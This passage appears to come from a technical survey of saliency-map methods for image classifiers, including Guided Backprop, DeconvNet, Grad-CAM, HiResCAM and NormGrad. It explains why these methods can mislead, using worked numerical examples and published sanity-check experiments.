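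Zeiler and Fergus introduced DeconvNet in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. In 2014, Springenberg and colleagues combined its rule with that of the true gradient to make Guided Backprop. The three rules let a signal back through a ReLU under different conditions:

- True gradient: the ReLU's input in the forward pass was positive.
- DeconvNet: the signal arriving from above is positive, whatever the forward input was.
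- Guided Backprop: both are positive.

The table applies these rules to a layer of four units.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input to the ReLU | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Signal arriving from above | 5 | 4 | −6 | −3 |
| True gradient | 5 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| DeconvNet | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Backprop | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 3 is on, and raising its activation would lower the logit, so the true gradient passes −6. DeconvNet and Guided Backprop both discard this value. Suppose a pixel feeds units 1 and 3 with a weight of 1 each. The logit's derivative with respect to that pixel is 5 − 6 = −1, so a slight increase in brightness lowers the logit, but Guided Backprop gives the pixel a score of 5. DeconvNet also sends a signal of 4 through unit 2, which was off and had no effect on the output.

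### Why Guided Backprop redraws the image

Consider a patch of two pixels with values (2, 1) and eight filters, without biases, whose weights point in evenly spaced directions. Four of them respond positively to the patch: (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7), (0, 1) and (0.7, −0.7). The other four are the negatives of these, so they are off. The "dog" logit weights the four active units by +1, −1, +1 and −1, and the "cat" logit weights them by −1, +1, −1 and +1.

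| | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | (−0.4, 1) | (0.4, −1) |
| Guided Backprop | (1, 1) | (1.4, 0) |

The gradients for the two classes are exact opposites, while both Guided Backprop results point roughly the same way as the patch. A filter is active only if its weights point within 90 degrees of the patch. Guided Backprop adds the weights of active filters and never subtracts any, so the sum must also point within 90 degrees of the patch. With thousands of filters instead of eight, the components perpendicular to the patch would cancel, and Guided Backprop would produce a copy of the patch for both classes.

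DeconvNet lacks this property because its backward pass does not depend on whether a filter is active. If the dog logit also has weights of +1 on the inactive filters (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and negative weights on the other two inactive filters, DeconvNet returns (0, 0).

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. Their network has one convolutional layer with ReLUs and one fully connected layer, with no biases. It is untrained, and every weight is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c. If v is a weight in the top layer, w the weights of a filter and y an image patch, then

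E[max(v, 0)] = c/√(2π)

E[w | w·y > 0] = c√(2/π) · y/‖y‖

The first line is the average signal that Guided Backprop passes back to a filter, and the second is the average weight vector of the active filters. Because v and w are independent, the average contribution to the map is the product of these two averages, which is the patch multiplied by a constant. Putting all the patches back in place reproduces the image for any class.

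The same calculation explains why the true gradient and DeconvNet both produce random noise in this network. The true gradient keeps negative values of v, so the first average is zero. DeconvNet includes filters that are off, so the second average is zero.

The proof also assumes that all patches have the same length ‖y‖. If their lengths differ, the formula still scales them all to the same length. The pattern within each patch is preserved, but faint patches appear as strong as bright ones in the recovered picture.

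The averages are accurate only if the network has enough filters, and it needs fewer if the filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters with 3 × 3 × 3 weights would keep the error below 0.1. In practice, a random network with 64 filters of 7 × 7 × 3 gave a recognisable cat. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units did worse, even on a picture shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Each of its units has 12,288 weights, compared with 147 per filter, so averaging out the noise takes far more units. Guided Backprop's sharp maps therefore depend on local connections as well as the changed ReLU rule.

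### How max pooling helps DeconvNet

When a max-pooling layer was added to the random network, DeconvNet produced a recognisable cat instead of noise. Suppose the four filter responses in a pooling window are −1, 3, −2 and 1. Max pooling selects the 3, so in the backward pass DeconvNet sends its signal only to that unit, which was active. The pooling switch therefore partly replaces the ReLU gate that DeconvNet leaves out.

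It is an imperfect substitute. If all four responses are negative, the ReLU sets them to zero, but the switch still selects one, so DeconvNet sends a signal through a unit that was off. In the first window, the unit with a response of 1 was on but receives no signal. Nie and colleagues suggest that these errors cause the strange textures in DeconvNet's maps.

### Trained networks filter the picture

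Guided Backprop and DeconvNet reproduced the cat photograph in fine detail with an untrained VGG-16, but much of the background disappeared with a trained one. Nie and colleagues explain that trained filters no longer point in all directions. First-layer filters mostly respond to edges, so patches without edges activate few units and drop out of the map, and later convolutional layers remove more.

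To find out which layers matter, they kept VGG-16's trained weights up to a chosen layer and randomised everything above it. With all but the last few convolutional layers trained, Guided Backprop's map was almost the same as in the fully trained network. Randomising a single early convolutional layer, with the rest left trained, changed the map far more than randomising a single late one.

The DeconvNet and Guided Backprop maps also hardly depended on the class. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the average distance between the maps for two randomly chosen logits was much larger for the plain gradient than for either of these methods. This is compatible with the pictures in which Mahendran and Vedaldi saw little difference between neurons, because a pixel-by-pixel distance also counts changes in the speckle, and two speckled maps can differ at every pixel while covering the same object.

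In another experiment, Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the DeconvNet and Guided Backprop maps hardly changed. They conclude that the gradient highlights the pixels that matter for the decision. The experiment does not fully support this conclusion, because a gradient map can also change a great deal after an imperceptible alteration that doesn't change the label.

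Their theoretical argument for trained networks also has a gap. They plotted the weights of two neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, found very similar distributions, and inferred that the two neurons would produce nearly the same map. But two neurons can have identical distributions with the weights in different places, as the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) do. The case for trained networks therefore rests on the experiments.

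### The same behaviour in other methods

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested a wider range of methods that alter the backward rule, including RectGrad and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They started the backward pass from two unrelated random vectors instead of a logit and compared the signals that reached the early layers. For every altered rule except DeepLIFT's, the two signals became almost parallel in VGG-16 or ResNet-50, typically with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. These rules therefore produced nearly the same picture regardless of the signal from the last layers.

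Rules that multiply the signal only by positive numbers make different signals from the top of the network more alike at each layer. Suppose each layer replaces a signal (a, b) with (0.6a + 0.4b, 0.4a + 0.6b). After three layers, (1, 0) becomes (0.504, 0.496) and (0, 1) becomes (0.496, 0.504), so two opposite signals are almost indistinguishable. Guided Backprop also uses negative weights, so this argument doesn't cover it, and Sixt and colleagues rely on Nie and colleagues' analysis there.

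Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a single explanation for all these rules, including RectGrad and some versions of LRP. Each rule discards terms that would pull the result away from the layer's activations, so each backward step moves the signal closer to those activations, and the final step moves it closer to the image. Their version of the recovery theorem requires only that the weights be equally likely to point in any direction, not that they be Gaussian. In an untrained VGG-16, non-Gaussian weights that met this condition worked as well as Gaussian ones. Weights drawn independently from −1 to 1, which favour the diagonals, worked noticeably worse and distorted the colours.

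The maps lost much of the picture when Zheng and colleagues set most of the upper weights to zero instead of randomising them. Unlike random weights or the eight filters, the few remaining weights don't point in many directions.

One proposal is to treat a Guided Backprop map as a filtered picture of the network's input, not as a score for each pixel. To test this, Guided Backprop maps were fed back into a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network's final-layer output stayed much the same for some images and changed drastically for others. The network had classified the original image correctly more often when the output stayed much the same. Using the maps this way is reasonable, and it doesn't require them to explain why the network chose one class over another.

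### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for any saliency method. The first checks whether the map changes when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. They randomised the layers cumulatively, starting nearest the output and working back to the input, and computed a new map at each stage. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained.

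In the second test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, the maps can't show how images relate to their labels.

They used an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and Fashion MNIST, and measured similarity in four ways:

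- Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels' scores.
- The same correlation after taking absolute values.
- SSIM (structural similarity), which compares small patches of two maps by their average, their spread and how closely they vary together.
- The correlation between histograms of gradients, which describe the direction of edges in each part of a map.

Absolute values can reverse the verdict. If a map's scores change from (4, −3, 2, −1) to (−4, 3, −2, 1), the rank correlation is −1 with the signs and +1 without them. The results reflect this:

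| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes, but SSIM stays high | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change almost at once, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided Backprop | No change reported | Map changes, but still covers most of the digit |

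Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass, while Guided Backprop fails, and so does Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop maps. They didn't test DeconvNet. Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than the gradient's, because its SSIM scores were about as high as those of the two methods that failed.

Adebayo and colleagues' result for Guided Backprop needs correcting because a bug in their code, which Sixt and colleagues confirmed, kept the maps identical even after the early layers had been randomised. In Sixt and colleagues' own test, the map did stay the same when they randomised the last layer of a VGG-16. So Guided Backprop's maps depend on the early layers but not the later ones, which agrees with Nie and colleagues' results on partly trained networks.

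Methods that multiply by the image still let its outlines into the map. If the pixels are (0, 9, 9, 0) and random numbers such as (0.3, −1.1, 0.7, 0.4) replace the gradient, the product is (0, −9.9, 6.3, 0), so the object is visible as the nonzero values. Adebayo and colleagues found the same effect with real images, especially those with a blank background. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues likewise found that multiplying by the input gives similar maps whatever the weights are. They also report that conclusions from images don't directly apply to text.

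### An untrained network can draw edges

Adebayo and colleagues compared some of these maps to the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Guided Backprop's maps were among the most similar to that output. But convolution can produce edges even in a plain gradient.

Suppose a network slides a single untrained filter with weights (1, −0.5) along the row 2, 2, 2, 7, 7, 7, applies a ReLU to each output, and sums the results. The five filter outputs are 1, 1, −1.5, 3.5 and 3.5, so the ReLU zeroes only the third, whose window spans the edge between 2 and 7. The gradient at the six pixels is 1, 0.5, −0.5, 1, 0.5 and −0.5. Apart from the two ends of the row, it is 0.5 within each uniform stretch, and −0.5 and 1 at the two pixels beside the edge. The edge appears in the gradient because the ReLU blocks the signal from that one window.

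With many random filters and random weights above them, these patterns cancel, so Nie and colleagues got noise from the plain gradient. An outline in a saliency map can therefore come from the photograph and the architecture alone.

### Whether the task decides the outcome

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that Adebayo and colleagues' results were partly due to the tasks they used. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a random network will respond to it, and a correct map of a trained network will highlight it too. The two maps may then agree even if the saliency method works perfectly. ImageNet photographs, with one object near the centre, could have the same effect.

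They designed tasks in which a trained network's output should depend mainly on one part of the image, while a random network's should not. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. Both were 99% accurate. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso belonged to one of the five classes that determined the label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy on this task.

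Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both produced maps that highlighted the relevant object and looked clearly different from those of a random network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer either method, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all. Their evidence is limited because they judged example maps by eye and reported no similarity scores.

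Their result is compatible with the finding that Guided Backprop ignores the class. The network for the paired photographs never has to recognise a baboon, so its convolutional layers can learn to filter baboons out like any other background, and they disappear from the map. The digit and shape networks were trained separately and have different filters. A harder test would use one network that can classify both objects and produce a map for each. Sixt and colleagues did this for one version of LRP, using VGG-16 and a photograph of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, and the two maps were almost identical.

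### Whether a bigger change is better

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. Part of their objection concerns SSIM, which includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is negligible, the factor is 0.9 for maps with a covariance of 0.9 and zero for two unrelated patterns of noise. A program that ignored the network and returned fresh random numbers each time would get an almost perfect score.

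The plain gradient may therefore have done well partly because its maps are speckled. One way to check would be to compare the maps of two nearly identical images in the same trained network. If those differ as much as the maps before and after randomisation, the randomisation test provides little information about the weights. Zheng and colleagues mention a later revision of the test that uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise, but note that it lacks a theoretical analysis.

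Another objection is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. The layers below are still trained, so if they don't respond to a patch of lake, the output can't depend on it, whatever the weights above. A faithful map will leave the lake dark both before and after randomising. Large activations also tend to stay important. Suppose one activation is five times as large as another and both get random weights. If the larger activation's contribution is positive, the smaller one's contribution exceeds it in only about 6% of draws.

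Skip connections preserve even more of the signal when a layer is randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with their original values, because much of the signal bypassed that layer. The network had changed only a little, so a map that changed completely would misrepresent it.

Zheng and colleagues dispute the role of large activations. They computed maps from only the largest 10% of activations in a layer, and then from only the smallest 10% of those above zero. In the upper layers of VGG-16, both maps were almost the same as the original, so activation size can't be the main reason these methods are insensitive to randomisation.

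Binder and colleagues also tested the methods on intact networks. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph with blurred copies and recorded how far the class probability fell. Guided Backprop did considerably better than the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their ranking in the randomisation tests. But blurring destroys the outlines that Guided Backprop highlights, and Guided Backprop did poorly in Hooker and colleagues' retraining tests, so its advantage may be specific to blurring.

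They recommend using randomisation only to test whether the weights affect the map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, and it makes the comparisons based on SSIM much weaker evidence.

### What a method proves by passing

If a method passes the test, its maps depend on the weights the experimenter changed. Any explanation of a trained network must depend on the network's weights, and an edge detector fails because its output does not. But a map can depend on every weight and still not help locate the evidence.

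The gradient of a linear classifier passes the weight-randomisation test, because randomising the weights changes the map completely, yet it can't show where an object is in a particular image. Similarly, suppose a method correctly highlights a dog, and then every map is shifted 100 pixels to the left, wrapping around at the border. The shifted maps depend on the weights exactly as much as the originals and have the same rank correlations before and after randomisation, but they highlight the wall beside the dog. In trained networks, the plain gradient also passes the test, yet it highlighted the empty block in BlockMNIST images.

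A randomisation test can't show whether a map highlights the right regions, though people sometimes treat a pass as evidence that it does. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised a vision transformer layer by layer and found little similarity between the maps before and after. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

Gradient × input and LRP can also pass the sanity checks after a small modification. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies them by comparing the gradients of all the logits and setting some pixels' scores to zero. The paper suggests that this may improve the maps, and calls for subtler tests that disrupt the network less.

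When a method fails such a check, we learn something about the layers involved. Sarpong and Commey still give Guided Backprop as their example of a method that fails. Its maps barely depend on the last layer, where the network compares "cat" with "dog", so they can't explain why it chose one over the other. They may still outline the animal, and a person who already knows where it is will probably find them convincing.

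## Taking position from the activations: Grad-CAM and its variants

Grad-CAM's maps are blurry but differ clearly between classes, whereas Guided Backprop's sharp maps barely depend on the class. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) stop the backward pass at a convolutional layer, normally the last one. They take position from that layer's feature maps and use the gradient only to calculate how much each map matters to the class.

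Let S be the logit, A_k(i, j) the value in cell (i, j) of feature map k, and Z the number of cells in a map. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over all the cells of each feature map, then uses the average as that map's weight:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S/∂A_k(i, j)

Grad-CAM(i, j) = ReLU(Σ_k α_k · A_k(i, j))

The averaging removes any spatial information in the gradient. In a 2 × 2 feature map, the gradients 8 0 / 0 0, 0 0 / 0 8 and 2 2 / 2 2 all average 2, so they produce the same Grad-CAM map.

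The final ReLU removes evidence against the class by setting negative values to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included it because negative values tend to come from other objects in the picture. Without it, the error in drawing boxes around ImageNet objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the image and rescales it to its own maximum, so the map can't show whether the class score is high or low. In one test, they altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog, although that class's probability was now about 10^−20. Selvaraju and colleagues regard this as robustness, but a person who saw only the map would not know that the probability was so low.

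Grad-CAM locates objects better than the plain gradient. Among the ImageNet photographs that VGG-16 classified correctly, Grad-CAM produced a good bounding box for about 62% and the plain gradient for about 56%, although the plain gradient had the help of a colour-segmentation program.

### Why Grad-CAM agrees with CAM

Grad-CAM generalises an earlier method, Class Activation Mapping (CAM), which works only for networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer. Changing the order of the sums in the logit of such a network gives

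S = b + (1/Z) Σ_ij [Σ_k w_k · A_k(i, j)]

The expression in square brackets is the CAM score of cell (i, j). Apart from the constant b, the scores sum to Z times the logit, so they divide the logit exactly among the locations.

As the backward pass showed, the gradient in this network is w_k/Z at every cell. Its average is also w_k/Z, so, before the ReLU,

Grad-CAM(i, j) = Σ_k (w_k/Z) · A_k(i, j) = CAM(i, j)/Z

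The factor 1/Z cancels out when software rescales the map. In this network, averaging the gradient discards nothing, because the gradient does not vary with position.

For the earlier 3 × 3 image with a bright spot and a faint one, Grad-CAM multiplies the feature map, 4 0 / 0 1, by the uniform gradient of 2. The result, 8 0 / 0 2, shows what each spot contributed, whereas the pixel gradient gave both spots the same score.

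CAM is harder to use on other networks. To use it on VGG-16, researchers had to replace the fully connected layers and retrain the network, which raised the classification error by about three percentage points. Grad-CAM needs no retraining, but the derivation above does not hold for networks that keep their fully connected layers.

### How averaging can reverse the answer

Suppose a network flattens a two-cell feature map and passes it to one linear layer. The activations are (1, 3) and the weights, which are also the gradients, are (2, −1). The contributions to the logit are 2 × 1 = 2 and −1 × 3 = −3, for a total of −1.

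| | Left cell | Right cell | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 3 | |
| Gradient | 2 | −1 | |
| Grad-CAM (average gradient of 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Gradient × activation | 2 | −3 | −1 |

Grad-CAM highlights the right-hand cell, which lowers the logit. Setting that cell to zero would raise the logit from −1 to 2.

Draelos and Carin identified this problem and proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies the gradient and the activation cell by cell before adding up the channels:

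HiResCAM(i, j) = Σ_k ∂S/∂A_k(i, j) · A_k(i, j)

HiResCAM is gradient × input, calculated at a feature map instead of the pixels. In the example it gives (2, −3), or (2, 0) after the ReLU that normally follows. It can change the sign of individual cells, whereas Grad-CAM can only scale a whole feature map or reverse all its signs.

Grad-CAM++, a variant intended for pictures with several objects, doesn't solve the problem. It discards negative gradients, multiplies the rest by factors based on higher derivatives, and averages over the locations. Since the higher derivatives of a ReLU network's logit are zero within a linear region, the calculation uses the exponential of the logit. This makes each factor 1/(2 + g·T), where g is the gradient at that cell and T is the sum of the activations in the feature map. In the example, T is 4, so the left cell's gradient becomes 2/(2 + 8) = 0.2 and the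 right cell's becomes 0. The average is 0.1 and the map is (0.1, 0.3), which still highlights the wrong cell. Grad-CAM++ scored far above the plain gradient in retraining tests, but those tests give higher scores to maps that form clumps.

### What HiResCAM guarantees

Draelos and Carin's proof covers networks in which the last convolutional layer feeds directly into a single fully connected layer. The logit is then

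S = b + Σ_k Σ_ij w_k(i, j) · A_k(i, j)

The gradient at each cell is w_k(i, j), so the HiResCAM scores are the numbers that the network adds up to get S − b. This is not true of Grad-CAM scores, because Grad-CAM replaces each w_k(i, j) with an average. Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee for either method if the network has several fully connected layers or if the map comes from an earlier layer.

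They compared the methods on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, using a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121. They removed the global average pooling from both networks because the two maps would otherwise have been identical. The differences they report therefore don't apply to the standard versions of these networks.

The measured distance between the map and the locations the network used was zero for HiResCAM on all 20 object classes, while Grad-CAM's averages ranged from 0.63 to 3.03. HiResCAM's distances are zero by definition, because the reference was the list of contributions that HiResCAM itself computes. Grad-CAM's distances show that the weights in trained networks vary enough between locations for averaging them to change the map.

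Grad-CAM's maps overlapped slightly better than HiResCAM's with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. As a percentage of the area covered by either the map or the outline, the overlap averaged 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM in the ResNet, and 29.4% and 28.9% in the DenseNet. Draelos and Carin argue that researchers must not use such scores to judge whether an explanation is correct. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a correct map will highlight the tracks and overlap poorly with the outline of the train.

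Draelos and Carin also showed pairs of maps to 42 online workers without naming the methods. The workers more often judged Grad-CAM's map to be smoother or rounder for all 20 classes, and more focused on the object for 18 of them. So Grad-CAM's maps tend to be more convincing, even though they misrepresent the network's calculation. In two chest scans that Draelos and Carin chose as examples, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A doctor who trusted the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected a network that correctly based its predictions on the lungs.

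### A network that cannot see the bottom of the picture

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network for which part of the correct map is known. They removed the last max-pooling layer from a VGG-16 and permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine of the 14 rows of the last feature maps to the first fully connected layer, so the bottom 54 rows of a 224-row image cannot affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet validation photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without this restriction.

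They then made two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blocked part. They made each picture in the first set by joining pieces of two ImageNet photographs. For the second set, they used an image generator, prompting it for one animal stacked on top of another.

Their measure is the square root of the sum of the squared scores in the blocked area, divided by the same quantity for the whole map. It isn't the share of the map in that area. A uniform map would score 49 out of 100, because the blocked area is 24% of the image and the square root of 0.24 is 0.49.

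| Method | How it weights the feature maps | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | By their main shared pattern, without using the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Opti-CAM | By searching for the weights whose map, used as a mask, gives the highest class score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | By averaging rescaled positive gradients | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | By averaging gradients, with active cells counting more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
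| Grad-CAM | By averaging gradients | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | By how far the class score drops without each feature map | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Score-CAM | By the class score when each feature map masks the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | By the gradient at each location | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A Grad-CAM map with a score of 22.7 has only about 5% of its total squared intensity in the blocked area. But the correct value is zero, and the heatmaps visibly highlight animals that have no effect on the prediction.

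Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM use no gradients and did about as badly as Grad-CAM, so the gradient isn't the cause. The failing methods all give a feature map the same weight at every location. Convolutional layers respond to a cat's ear wherever it is. If ears in the upper part of the picture raise the score, the "ear" feature map gets a positive weight, and the ear in the blocked part is highlighted too. The resulting heatmap shows where the picture contains features that the network uses somewhere in it.

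The gradient, however, is exactly zero in the blocked rows. Here a person needs the gradient's own position, and averaging destroys that information.

### The theorem about random networks

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a smaller network, with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer whose weights for the lower half of the image are zero. All the other weights are random, with mean zero and standard deviation τ. If the network has V filters, and V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score at any location is at least

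((V − 20)/√V) · √(h′w′/(16π)) · (τ²/(hw)) · ‖m‖

Here h × w is the size of the feature map before pooling, h′ × w′ is its size afterwards, and ‖m‖ is the norm of the vector of pixel values in the image patch under that location. The bound is positive wherever the patch isn't black, and is the same in the blocked and visible halves.

The proof relies on the final ReLU. The weights α_k are as likely to be negative as positive, so before the ReLU the score at any location averages zero. The ReLU sets negative scores to zero, which makes the average positive. The theorem describes an average over many random networks. In any one of them, the score at an active location has an even chance of being zero.

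A trained network has learned which features support a class, so the experiment is better evidence about the maps people actually use than the theorem is. Taimeskhanov and colleagues justify the single linear layer by noting that it has been the dominant design since ResNet. But a ResNet averages each feature map before that layer, so the layer can't weight locations differently, and this failure can't occur at the last feature maps. In a shorter version for a 2025 conference, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, they advise using all methods of this family with caution, which is too broad for a standard ResNet where this fault is concerned.

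### Why Grad-CAM fails at earlier layers

Grad-CAM maps are much worse when computed at earlier layers, even though those layers have larger feature maps and so should give more precise maps. Selvaraju and colleagues attributed this to the earlier layers' smaller receptive fields, meaning that each cell is affected by a smaller part of the image. Rebuffi and colleagues give a different explanation, based on Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients.

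Suppose an early feature map detects fur and has an activation of 3 on a dog and 3 on a cat in the same photograph. Later layers combine fur with other features, so the gradient of the dog logit is 2 on the dog and −1 on the cat. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the average gradient, 0.5, so both animals get 1.5. Multiplying each activation by the gradient in its own cell gives 6 for the dog and −3 for the cat. In the last layer, the features differ between dogs and cats, so a single weight per feature map is enough to separate them, but in earlier layers separating them requires the gradient at each position.

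Rebuffi and colleagues tested the maps on 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 with the pointing game, which counts a hit if the brightest point of a map falls on the named object or within 15 pixels of it. At most layers of a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored below 69.6%, the score for always pointing at the centre of the picture. Methods that keep the gradient's position did better than Grad-CAM at every layer except the last. Small receptive fields can't explain that difference, because all the methods have the same receptive fields at any given layer.

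### NormGrad

Rebuffi and colleagues' own method, NormGrad, scores a location by how much it would contribute to a training update. As with a shared bias, the gradient of the loss with respect to a convolution's weights is a sum over locations. For a 1 × 1 convolution with weights W, it is

∂L/∂W = Σ_u g_u x_uᵀ

where x_u is the list of activations entering the layer at location u and g_u is the list of gradients arriving there from above. Each location adds a grid of numbers, one for every pair of an activation and a gradient. NormGrad measures the size of the grid by squaring its numbers, adding them up and taking the square root, which works out to

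NormGrad(u) = ‖g_u‖ · ‖x_u‖

To apply this at any point in a network, they imagine an extra convolution there that leaves the activations unchanged.

For example, if a location has activations (4, 3) and gradients (3, −4), both vectors have norm 5, so NormGrad gives 5 × 5 = 25. HiResCAM's formula gives 12 − 12 = 0, because the evidence for the class and the evidence against it cancel. NormGrad therefore highlights locations where the activations and gradients are large, whether or not they favour the class. Selective NormGrad replaces negative products with zero, which leaves 12 and 0 here, and gives 12.

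The table shows the percentage of hits when each method used its best single layer. In the difficult photographs, the object covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other kind of object is present. Pointing at the centre scores 42.4% on these.

| Method | ResNet-50, all | ResNet-50, difficult | VGG-16, all | VGG-16, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 90.3 | 82.3 | 86.6 | 74.0 |
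| HiResCAM's formula | 90.2 | 81.9 | 86.4 | 74.5 |
| Selective NormGrad | 87.4 | 77.0 | 86.0 | 72.6 |
| NormGrad | 84.6 | 72.2 | 81.9 | 64.8 |
| Gradient alone | 83.9 | 70.3 | 86.6 | 66.4 |

Grad-CAM scores higher than both versions of NormGrad in every column and almost the same as HiResCAM's formula. The close match was expected in the ResNet-50, because both methods did best at the last feature maps, where they agree. The two maps can differ in VGG-16 because it has three fully connected layers, yet averaging the gradient hardly changed how often the brightest point landed on the object. However, the pointing game measures only this, and the blocked network shows that a map can highlight an animal in a part of the image that the network has no access to.

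The row for the gradient alone is direct evidence on whether gradients carry position. In VGG-16, on the full set of photographs, the gradient alone did best at the last set of feature maps, where its size pointed to the object as often as Grad-CAM did and 17 percentage points more often than the centre of the picture did. The photograph can influence this gradient through the max-pooling switches and the ReLUs between the fully connected layers. In the ResNet-50, where the gradient at the last feature maps is uniform, the gradient alone did best at a much earlier layer.

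Keeping the gradient's position also makes it possible to combine layers. When Rebuffi and colleagues merged the maps from several layers of VGG-16, HiResCAM's formula improved from 74.5% to 77.4% on the difficult photographs, while Grad-CAM fell from 74.0% to 67.8%. They chose the best of several ways of weighting the layers using the same photographs, so the improvement may be a little overstated.

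### Several objects of the same kind

A classifier produces one "dog" score for the whole picture, but an object detector produces a separate score for each box, and a segmentation network produces one for each pixel. If a picture contains two dogs, Grad-CAM's averaging is a serious handicap in explaining the box around the left one.

Suppose a feature map has an activation of 3 on each dog, and the gradient of the left box's score is 4 on the left dog and 0 on the right. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the average gradient, 2, so each dog gets 6. Multiplying each activation by the gradient at its own location gives 12 for the left dog and 0 for the right. Variants of Grad-CAM for detection and segmentation therefore weight each location separately. LayerCAM, a related method for locating objects, multiplies each activation by its gradient if the gradient is positive and by zero otherwise,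 which also lets it work at earlier layers.

### From 49 cells to 50,176 pixels

A ResNet-50 halves the width and height of its input five times, so a 224 × 224 image becomes a 7 × 7 feature map. A CAM or Grad-CAM map at that layer contains 49 numbers, each covering a square of 32 × 32 pixels. Software fills in the other values by interpolation. Between neighbouring cells of 8 and 0, it adds values such as 6, 4 and 2, which the network did not produce. The soft edge of the coloured region comes from this interpolation and does not show where the evidence ends.

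VGG-16's last feature maps are 14 × 14, which is still too coarse for thin objects. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph in which Grad-CAM missed the bicycles and suggest that low resolution is the reason. Guided Grad-CAM restores fine detail, but most of that detail comes from the image.

Interpolation also assumes that each cell describes the square of the image beneath it. But each cell in VGG-16's last feature maps is the output of 13 convolutions and four rounds of pooling, so its receptive field is 196 pixels wide. In a ResNet-50, the receptive field is more than 400 pixels wide, so a cell in the middle of the map can depend on every pixel of the image.

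In the blocked network, the fully connected layers receive only the top five of the 14 rows of cells. These five rows lie over the top 80 rows of pixels, but their receptive fields reach down to row 170. HiResCAM correctly gives zero to the nine blocked rows of cells, so its enlarged map is blank over 61% of the image. Only 24% of the image has no effect on the prediction. Pixels in the other 37% can change the prediction, but the map will never highlight them.

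For example, if a row of pixels (0, 0, 0, 5) passes through three convolutional layers that each copy every value one place to the left, the last feature map is (5, 0, 0, 0). If the network then averages this map and applies a linear layer, the heatmaps from CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all highlight the left end of the row, which is correct for the feature map. But only the rightmost pixel affects the output, and the pixel gradient is nonzero only there.

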